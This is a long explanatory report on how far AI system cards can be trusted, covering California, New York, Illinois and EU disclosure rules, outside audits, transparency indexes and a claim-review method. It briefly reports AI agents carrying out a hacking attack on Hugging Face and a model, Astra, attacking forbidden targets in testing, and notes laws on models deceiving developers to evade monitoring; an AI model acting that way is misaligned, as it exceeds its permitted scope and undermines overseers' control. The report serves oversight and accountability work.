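A condition protects nobody if the people who use the model don't know about it. A clinic's lawyer may have read the contract, but the receptionist who switches on the new software probably hasn't. Neither the Gemini 3 Pro card nor the 3.8 Flash card gives any figure for how many customers read the conditions or how often they break them.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers could estimate the second figure by sampling requests, as far as its privacy rules allow. If it discouraged medical use and found that a tenth of its business customers used the model that way anyway, it would know the warning wasn't working and that it needed to test those uses.

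The clinic can use the nurse's log to measure how many messages bypass the control. Over four weeks, its software should send her about 240 Polish messages written without special letters. If her log contains only 180, about a quarter of those messages bypassed it. About six of the missing 60 were probably urgent, and the model will have marked one or two of those as routine.

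## What does the law require a card to say, and who checks it?

The clinic can count its own patients' messages, but it has to take the developer's word that the model missed 30 of 120 urgent ones in testing. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require large AI developers to disclose some of their safety work to the public and some to regulators, but they have done much less to make sure that an outsider checks it.

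### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of these companies must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must contain:

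- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses;
- any restrictions or conditions that apply to its use in general.

A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. It can put these summaries in its system card.

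SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or an act such as theft or assault without meaningful human supervision, or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't cover a wrong dose in a patient's letter, a biased answer or bad advice to a teenager. The developer has to list the languages the model supports, such as Polish, but doesn't have to report how well the model works in them.

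The law also sets no quality standard for the tests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, explains that the bill doesn't prescribe "any particular standards" for the disclosures. A large developer could publish something like this invented report:

"We released the model on 3 March. It writes text in English, Spanish and Polish. We intend it for office work, and customers may not use it for anything illegal. We ran three tests for catastrophic risk under our framework and found the risk acceptable. An outside evaluator ran a fourth test. Our safety committee approved the release."

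This might well satisfy SB 53 if it included a web address and a contact form, since the law doesn't define how detailed a summary has to be, but it would score close to zero under STREAM.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Readers therefore have some reason to trust a specific claim, such as "the model scored below our danger threshold in all ten runs." But the company's lawyers also have a reason to prefer "the model met our launch thresholds," which is much harder to prove false.

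A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest companies that count as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the penalty section doesn't apply to them.

The most demanding part of SB 53 may be the developer's duty to follow its own framework, because this makes a voluntary promise legally binding. A watchdog group has already accused OpenAI of breaching that duty with GPT-5.3-Codex. But the developer writes the framework, including the rule for deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new report. It can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

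To address opponents' concerns, lawmakers dropped the bill's requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut its maximum penalty from $10 million and raised its revenue threshold from $100 million, according to the committee's analysis. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the final law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. It expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

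### The European Code of Practice

The European Union asks developers for more evidence than California does, but most of it goes to regulators. The AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

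Signatories complete a Model Documentation Form for each model, covering its size, inputs and outputs, licence, intended and restricted uses, training data, and the computing power and energy used to train it. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request the form. Companies that build the model into their own products can request the entries meant for them, and the developer normally has 14 days to reply. A Polish hospital that builds its own letter-writing system with the model would probably qualify, so it could get information that isn't in the public card. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing the form's contents but doesn't require them to publish it.

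The safety evidence goes into a separate document, the Safety and Security Model Report. Developers write one for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has systemic risk. Developers normally have to give the report to the AI Office by the time they release the model.

In the Model Report, the developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how large its safety margins are, and under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. The developer must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so it can't show only its best ones. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer may remove sensitive details first.

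The Code requires independent outside evaluators as well as the developer's own tests, with two exemptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. It is also exempt if it searches early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one, for example after a public call that stays open for 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The first exemption avoids repeating weeks of work for each small update, but it relies on the developer's judgement that the update is no more dangerous, which is one of the things an outside evaluator would check.

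The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

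### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's overview of the new rules, *United States*. Like SB 53, it requires safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. It differs mainly in oversight. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations.

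Illinois signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the Act's bans on false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework begin on 1 January 2027. The duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports, and to report incidents within 72 hours, begin a year later.

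Most importantly, Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Developers will publish redacted summaries and send the full reports to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with its own safety framework. Suppose the framework calls for one biology test before each release. An auditor could confirm that the developer ran the test, recorded the score and held the required meeting, even if the test had only 20 easy questions. The audit would still be useful because readers would know that the test took place, but it wouldn't necessarily show that the test could have detected a dangerous model.

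These laws also help people elsewhere. A hospital in Ohio, for example, will be able to read the same audit summaries as one in Chicago. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, each of the three state laws covers any frontier developer whose models are accessible to users in that state, which in practice means every major one. OpenAI, which endorsed the Illinois bill, wrote that the three laws "are beginning to create a de facto national framework."

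### What regulators see

The table compares what the laws and the Code give the public with what they give the authorities.

| Information | Public | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| California: risks of a released model | Summaries in the transparency report, possibly with redactions | The same report, while the developer keeps the redacted text for five years |
| California: risks from a model's use inside the company | Nothing, unless the developer chooses to publish it | A summary, normally every three months |
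| California: critical safety incidents | Anonymous, combined information once a year, from 2027 | A report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| EU: Model Documentation Form | Whatever the developer chooses to publish | The completed entries, on request |
| EU: Safety and Security Model Report | A summary in some cases | The full report |
| Illinois: annual audit, from 2028 | A redacted summary | The full report |

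California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, which leaves a large gap in what the public can see about models used internally. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved two OpenAI models, one of which OpenAI hadn't released. Even after the attack, SB 53 didn't yet require a public report on the unreleased model.

The law requires developers to report an incident to the state only if it is critical, which usually means that it involves death, injury or a catastrophe. An incident also counts as critical if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in by AI agents that physically harmed nobody would probably have to meet this second definition. Otherwise, the law wouldn't require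 the developer to report it.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, apparently relying on older laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports claims of public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, but mentions none under SB 53. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

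OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, and that the suit singled it out for something every major lab had found. No court has ruled on the claims. If the stonewalling allegation is true, even officials with legal powers can have trouble getting information that a card leaves out. A filing with a regulator also doesn't amount to approval, because neither SB 53 nor the Code requires officials to confirm that a card is accurate before the model goes on sale.

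### How California's law is working

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify the companies' claims.

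More than a year after the law passed, the study treats some basic questions as open, including which companies such laws should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Companies are already making disclosures under SB 53, but the state still has to build much of its ability to check those disclosures. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in January, after comparing the law with ten principles for AI governance and finding only partial or vague agreement.

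Three of the study's contributors have since moved to organisations it concerns: one writer to Anthropic, one adviser to OpenAI, and another writer to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential reports. Carnegie discloses all three moves. They show how small the field is and why it's hard to find evaluators with the right expertise and no ties to a developer, though they don't show that the study is biased.

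Two California laws signed in September 2026 create a compulsory register of AI auditors and a voluntary, state-recognised tier above it. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Registration was due to become compulsory in 2029, but the governor has since ordered the state to bring some deadlines forward by about a year.

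### Four levels of outside checking

Developers use phrases such as "external testing" for very different amounts of scrutiny.

At the lowest level, the developer quotes people it invited to try the model. If a card quotes a virologist who found the answers "no better than a textbook," the reader doesn't know what she asked, how long she had, or whether she also said something less favorable. The quotation is some evidence that an expert tried the model, but the developer controls everything else.

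The next kind of check is independent testing with limited access. Outsiders choose their own tests and report their own results, but usually work under tight limits. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators often get only black-box access, which means they can send the model requests and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning, but can't look inside it.

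Even a limited test can change what readers conclude from a card. OpenAI's hidden-answer test found no attacks by Astra on forbidden targets, but the UK institute's hacking exercises found some. A reader who had seen only OpenAI's result would have had much less reason to worry about whether Astra respects limits elsewhere.

At the third level, outsiders review the developer's internal evidence, including unpublished results, test logs and the reasoning behind the release decision. They can discover things that no new test would reveal. Suppose a card reports that a model scored 40% on a weapons test, below the 50% that would have triggered stronger safeguards. The logs might show that the team ran the test five times and left out the last run, in which the model scored 54%, because of a supposed technical fault. A reviewer who reads the logs can find the omitted run and examine the fault.

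A full audit covers the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditors would also judge the company's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They might interview staff, check how the company uses unreleased models, and examine its protection against theft.

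Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors take less on trust from the company, see more non-public information and look at risks across the company. At the fourth, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. A card that mentions a "full audit" should state the audit's assurance level, since even a good audit today can't rule out determined deception by the company.

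The more thorough a check is, the more reassuring it is when it finds nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that one card in ten leaves out a serious problem. If a week of outside testing would find 30% of such problems and it finds nothing, the chance that the card leaves one out falls from 10% to about 7%. If a review of the internal evidence would find 80% of them and it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. Real detection rates are probably very hard to measure, but a card that mentions only "external testing" doesn't give readers enough detail even to guess which case applies.

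### Access, payment and publication

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they get. In their terms, grey-box access goes beyond black-box access by giving evaluators limited internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets evaluators examine the model's internal workings in full and retrain it.

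Suppose a model names a dangerous strain in 2% of its answers to a question about a pathogen. A black-box tester would need about 150 answers for a 95% chance of seeing that name at least once. If the name is a single word, a grey-box tester can read the 2% directly from the model's probabilities, which is a big advantage when testers have only a few days.

Under the EU Code, evaluators get "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access with little background information might be suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model. They suggest grey-box access and substantial information for a large jump in ability, and white-box access and full information for a decision that depends on the evaluation. This is their interpretation, so a developer could meet the Code's wording with less access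 or information unless the Commission insists on more.

Access does not make evaluators independent if they depend on the developer for their next contract. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the lawmaker behind California's register, sees a possible conflict of interest because evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs." Even unpaid evaluators can face this pressure, because a developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can give someone else early access to its next model.

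Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and new ways of paying for audits. California's register will forbid auditors to check their own earlier work or to staff an audit with anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the company in the past 12 months. In November 2026, an expert panel advising the governor recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that an auditor's next job would depend less on writing a favourable report. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the panel also wants compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and release. Legislators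 would have to turn the panel's recommendations into law.

Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments based on non-public information, usually under contracts the public never sees. The researchers propose letting a company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public might get a redacted version, while the company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full report. Each finding would also come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and would expire when they stop being true, for example when the developer changes the filters.

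*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators attach this kind of context to their results. An audit card would describe who the auditors are, what they examined, which methods they used, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Staufer and colleagues found that most existing evaluation reports left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access. An invented entry could be short:

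"The developer paid us a fixed fee, agreed before we started. We had access to the 3 March version for four working days, through the ordinary interface and with filters off. We could read the model's reasoning but not the developer's own test results. The developer could correct factual errors and ask us to remove details that would help an attacker. We removed one paragraph about a jailbreak and changed none of our conclusions."

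A reader would know from this that the evaluators had little time, couldn't have noticed a suppressed internal result, and were paid a fee that didn't depend on the outcome.

### Are audits worth the trouble?

Developers have three reasonable objections to deeper checks. The first is that the checks take staff time and money. Someone at the company has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the people who know how to do this may not have time. Standard terms and a single contact person would help. The cost of an annual audit also matters less for the companies that Illinois covers, each with revenue above $500 million, than for a start-up.

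Secrecy is harder to deal with. An evaluator who can use a model without safeguards could misuse it, and one who sees how the filters work could leak a way around them. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry trade secrets from one to another. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and note that other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. But readers can't check reasoning that is kept confidential, so they need to know who paid the evaluator and what the evaluator saw.

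Some outside assessments take more than 20 business days, so waiting to test the final version of a model may delay its release. Starting with an earlier checkpoint saves the developer time, but the results may not apply to the model that customers get. A sensible compromise is to do the long assessment on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one. Things that change slowly, such as who can overrule the safety team, can wait for the annual audit.

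*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for audits, but several of its contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and some of these organisations would probably get more work if audits became compulsory. The paper still makes one convincing point, that publishing more can't replace outside checks when the important evidence has to stay secret.

Audits add much less on subjects that a buyer can test. An auditor who spends a month on biological weapons learns nothing about whether the model writes the right dose in a Polish letter. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, co-wrote a paper that similarly warns that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company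 Behavior* (2026). The hospital would get more from paying two doctors to read 400 of its own letters than from paying for a more thorough audit of the developer.

Bogen also argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." An auditor can find that a developer skipped a test, but the model stays on sale unless someone is able and willing to act. In Illinois, the Attorney General will receive the full audit report and will be the only official who can enforce the law through the civil courts. A buyer can also set its own terms. The hospital's contract could require the developer to hand over each audit summary when it comes out and to report any serious finding it hasn't fixed within 30 days. If the developer didn't comply, the contract could let the hospital leave without a penalty.

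## Do published scores of cards measure their quality?

A hospital that can't audit a developer may look up someone else's rating of the developer's documents. Such ratings save a lot of reading, but two from December 2025 reached opposite conclusions about xAI, the maker of Grok. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) gave xAI about 80%, which put it among the best-documented developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave it 14 out of 100, which tied for last place.

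### How a total depends on its weights

A score needs a list of items, a rule for giving credit, a weight for each item and a way to combine them into a total. In the invented example below, two scorers give a card 1 for a detailed entry, 0.5 for a vague one and 0 for none. One scorer worries mostly about catastrophic misuse, and the other is choosing a model for a hospital.

| Item | Card A | Card B | Misuse weights | Hospital weights |
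|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of weapons and hacking skills | 1 | 0.5 | 40% | 20% |
| Jailbreak results | 1 | 0.5 | 30% | 20% |
| Results by language | 0 | 1 | 10% | 30% |
| Do-not-use conditions | 0.5 | 1 | 20% | 30% |
| **Total for card A** | | | 80% | 55% |
| **Total for card B** | | | 65% | 80% |

Card A scores 15 points higher than the other card with the first set of weights and 25 points lower with the second. Both sets of weights are reasonable for the person who chose them, so a total means little to a reader who hasn't seen the weights.

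A card's score also depends on how credit is given. Card A gets full marks for its jailbreak results whether the attacks worked 2% or 60% of the time, because the scorer only checks that the developer reported the results in detail.

### The AI Transparency Atlas

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang drew up their list from the EU AI Act's documentation requirements, an earlier edition of the Transparency Index, and existing documents. They read the documentation for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different names. Someone who searches a card for "out-of-scope use" can therefore easily miss the entry if it has another name.

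The resulting framework has eight sections. Safety evaluation carries 25% of the weight, and critical risk, which includes weapons, hacking and child safety, carries 20%. Mamirov and colleagues write that the sections contain 23 subsections, but their table of weights lists 36.

Some of the smaller weights are odd. A developer earns 1% of the score for red-teaming results but 2% for the token count (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes). Out-of-scope uses count for 3%, the same as a general overview of the model. The list has no entry for baselines, the number of trials or the checkpoint tested. A card could therefore score high without the details that STREAM requires for interpreting a test.

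To score each subsection, a program searches the web for relevant passages in model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then label what it finds as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority decides. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total.

xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic came out at about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The models lost the most points on deception (148 in total), hallucinations (124) and child safety evaluations (116). Each of those subsections is worth 4 points per model, or 200 for all 50, so the models apparently lost about three quarters of the available points on deception.

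### Did anyone check the program's scores?

Mamirov and colleagues report neither a comparison with human scorers nor how often the three language models agreed. They say they validated the program on several kinds of model, including vision models and open and closed models. This shows the program can process varied documents, but not that its labels are correct.

The paper doesn't list the 50 models, give the number of points for a "mentioned" label, or explain what happens when the three language models used as raters choose three different labels. It also doesn't name the three raters, so a reader can't check whether one of them was rating its own maker's documents.

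A majority vote removes some mistakes if the judges make them independently. If each of the three language models were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, at least two would be right about 90% of the time. But all three read the same search results, so if the search misses the relevant page, they will probably all answer "absent" and the vote won't help.

Wan and colleagues did compare a program with people, but only at finding information. An AI agent and their own team each searched for material on six companies. On average, the agent found more than the team for 13 of the 100 items per company, and the team found more for 8. The agent was clearly useful, but it also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, and spotting this often took an expert. A program that scores documents without a human check could give credit for such material.

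The agent did worst on questions about training data and computing power, where it missed up to eight items per company and found at most one that the team had missed. Wan and colleagues think this is because answering these questions usually requires reading a few documents closely, such as model cards. This suggests that automated scoring may work poorly for cards in particular.

### Two indexes scored by people

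The Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in 2023, rates companies that build foundation models, which are large models that other products rely on. The 2025 edition scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items worth one point each. Thirty-four items concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and cost; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and protections; and 36 concern its distribution and use.

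Two team members scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then had a week to respond. After their corrections and new disclosures, the average score rose by 9.71 points, so a company's score partly reflects how much effort it put into answering. The final average was about 41. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney came last.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) rates how responsibly nine companies behave. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, and seven outside experts gave letter grades for the domains they knew, weighting the indicators within each domain as they chose. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain scores, on a scale that runs up to 4.3.

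Anthropic led with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C). xAI scored 0.65 (F). OpenAI's grade is a C in the results table but a C+ in the accompanying text, so the number is safer to use than the letter.

Most of the AI Safety Index has little to do with cards. One domain covers companies' plans for controlling very advanced AI, and another covers their legal structure and protection of whistleblowers. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The domain closest to what a system card covers is risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities, elicitation, outside testing and bug bounties, and no company scored above a C+ there either.

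### Why xAI scored 80%, 14 and F

| | AI Transparency Atlas | Transparency Index | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| What it rates | Public documentation of 50 models | Disclosure by 13 companies | Safety practices of nine companies |
| Who gives the scores | Three language models | Two researchers per item | Seven experts |
| Weights | 45% on safety evaluation and critical risk | Equal | Each expert decides |
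| xAI's result | About 80% | 14 out of 100 | 0.65 out of 4.3 (F) |
| Grok version | Grok 4.1 reviewed, scored versions not listed | Grok 3 | Grok 4.1 for risk assessment |

Differences in weighting can't explain much of the gap between 80% and 14. The Atlas puts more weight on safety, while the Transparency Index includes many questions about data and computing power. But xAI got no points in the index for risks or for protections built into the model, so its score would have been zero if those sections had carried all the weight. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, a summary of the index, also reports that xAI shared no information on either subject.

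xAI got four of its 14 points for information about the model's release, such as a change log and terms of use. It got six for its policies on how the model should behave and how people may use it, two for protections for people who build on the model, and one each for computing power and capabilities.

Part of the gap may come from a real improvement. The Transparency Index rated Grok 3, xAI's main model in May 2025. By the time Mamirov and colleagues did their review, xAI had published a card for Grok 4.1 that covered refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous knowledge. The Atlas also gave credit for anything relevant that its program found on the web, whereas the Transparency Index required specific disclosures. To get credit on risks, for example, a company had to test the model before release and publish the results when the model came out.

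The AI Safety Index is a better comparison with the Atlas because its risk assessment domain, where xAI got a D-, used the Grok 4.1 card. One expert found "gaping holes", including no results on whether the model could do AI research, and weak elicitation. The Atlas has no item for either subject, so neither problem could have lowered xAI's Atlas score. The three language models judged whether xAI had written about the listed subjects in detail, while the experts judged whether its testing was good enough.

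xAI's overall F says less about its card. The experts also marked the company down for reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors, and for having no body with clear authority over safety decisions. Those are good reasons to be wary of a supplier, but a company with the same record could still publish an excellent card.

A buyer interested in xAI's current model can't rely on any of the three results. The most recent, the AI Safety Index, used evidence up to 3 June 2026, and xAI released Grok 4.6 in August.

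### Twenty-two cards side by side

*Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with any kind of extensive model card. xAI had already published cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, so the claim holds only if those cards were not extensive. The Grok 4.1 card covered its tests of biology, chemistry and hacking in about two pages. If the claim is right, xAI's earlier documentation was thin, which fits the D- much better than the 80%.

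Free Systems, an online newsletter, collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. Anthropic's are the longest on average. Developers report anywhere from a handful of numerical tests to dozens, and they differ in whether they concentrate on the model's abilities or give more space to safety.

Campsie and colleagues write that the system cards in the collection average about 30,700 words, which would take most people around two hours to read. But the collection has 476,000 words across 22 documents, an average of only about 21,600. They don't say which documents the higher figure covers. It most likely covers only those called system cards and leaves out the shorter model cards.

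The numbers roughly fit this explanation. At most 15 documents of that average length would fit into the total. Free Systems' website for the collection lists 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that call their documents system cards, and two of those models share a card, so there are 15 cards. The other seven documents would then total about 15,000 words, or some 2,200 each. However, the website now lists 28 models, so the match with the original 22 documents could be a coincidence.

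Length is a poor guide to a card's quality. A developer may write 30,000 words because it ran many tests, or because it described a few at great length.

Even two long cards may be hard to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that releases often come with large tables of results but share few tests that allow a direct comparison.

Free Systems tried to solve this by putting the most useful findings for each model on something like a Pokémon card. The entry for GPT-6 Astra shows how easily a summary can leave out the conditions of a test. It gives a score of 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to work out unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, got that result with a set-up that included features designed by OpenAI. In the standard set-up, which the foundation uses to compare companies, Astra scored 62.7%. A buyer who compared the 99.9 with another model's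 standard score would greatly overestimate Astra's lead.

### Finding gaps and tracking change

The results for single items are usually more useful than the total. In the 2025 Transparency Index, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Two gave outsiders the code and prompts to repeat the capability tests. None reported how much the training data overlapped with the test questions. The hospital can ask its supplier about each of these gaps, starting with the overlap, because it could have raised any of the benchmark scores in the sales brochure.

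Liang and others (2024) had already found similar gaps in 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Of the 100 cards in the Atlas's sample, more than 90% covered evaluation metrics, but only about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses. Developers may have become better at reporting evaluations, or the smaller sample may have contained better cards.

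Scores are hard to compare across years because the people who run an index keep changing it. The Transparency Index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. But 55 of the 100 items were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made some of the others stricter. They had also added companies that scored badly, including xAI. So it is unclear how much of the fall came from developers disclosing less.

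Following one item over time avoids most of this problem. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. It clearly became less transparent about these items, even though it did well overall.

The same caution applies to rankings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 of its earlier indicators, which makes the editions easier to compare than those of the Transparency Index. But it also added two, on major safety incidents and military use, both in a domain where xAI got an F. xAI also didn't return the institute's survey, for the first time since the index began, so the experts had less information. Its practices may well have got worse, but the drop in rank doesn't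 show by how much.

### Writing for the score

Once buyers and journalists pay attention to a score, developers have a reason to write their cards to raise it, which can do some good. Before the 2025 Transparency Index, most companies that had promised the US government that they would protect their models from theft had published nothing about how they did so. Eight of the 13 companies in the index now describe their security measures, some of them because the researchers asked.

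The incentive seems weak at the top of the scale, though. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one.

The effect is worse when developers can earn points without telling readers anything useful. Mamirov and colleagues accept that a company might concentrate on the most heavily weighted sections. They reply that their program requires specific information, that scores from three language models are harder to game than scores from one, and that comparisons with other companies and earlier versions would reveal selective disclosure.

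The first reply is only partly convincing, because the program, like STREAM, can give full marks to a good description of an easy test. A developer that spent two pages describing one easy deception test would probably get all 4 points. A developer that ran ten difficult tests but summarised them in three vague sentences would get fewer, although it would know much more about its model. The second reply fails if all three language models are biased towards the same kind of writing.

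Comparing companies' scores would help only if the others hadn't learned the same trick, which would cost little to learn. Mamirov and colleagues offer developers a live dashboard that shows where they are losing points. Their program costs less than six cents per model to run, so a developer could use similar language models to score a hundred drafts of its card for a few dollars and publish the highest-scoring one.

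Scorers can prevent some of this by giving credit only for what outsiders can check. The Transparency Index counts an evaluation as reproducible only if the company has released the code and prompts. A company can't earn that point with better writing, and anyone who doubts the result can rerun the test. So far, only IBM has earned the point for its risk evaluations.

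## How can a reviewer judge a card step by step?

A score for a whole company can't tell a hospital whether to believe a particular claim in a card. For that, someone has to read the card and check it. Most of the work consists of comparing documents, so a careful reader without technical training can do nearly all of it:

1. Save dated copies of the card and the developer's safety framework, and note which version of the model each test used.
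2. List the few claims on which the release, or the organisation's own use, depends.
3. Find the result behind each claim, and check that the text, tables and totals agree.
4. Compare the result with the threshold in the framework that applied on the release date.
5. Compare the tests with those in the developer's previous card, and look for any that have disappeared.
6. Look for outside results, and for incidents since publication.
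7. Grade each claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or impossible to judge.

A claim is supported if published results for the released model, or a very similar one, back all of it. It is partly supported if the results back only a narrower claim or conflict with other results. A claim with no published evidence is unsupported, though it may still be true. If the developer relies on evidence it hasn't published, the claim is impossible to judge.

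In *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, Samadi (2026) recommends that reviewers record how well a document explains a claim separately from how much confidence the evidence deserves. Under this method, a developer gets little or no credit for work it may have done but didn't report. It can get some credit for redacted material if it explains what it removed and why.

### Five claims about GPT-5.3-Codex

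Suppose the hospital's software team wants to use GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, on the system that writes letters to patients. The reviewer saves OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety framework that applied that day. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document on how its practices fit SB 53 and the European Code, but the reviewer shouldn't use it to judge a release from February.

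Five claims matter most for the release:

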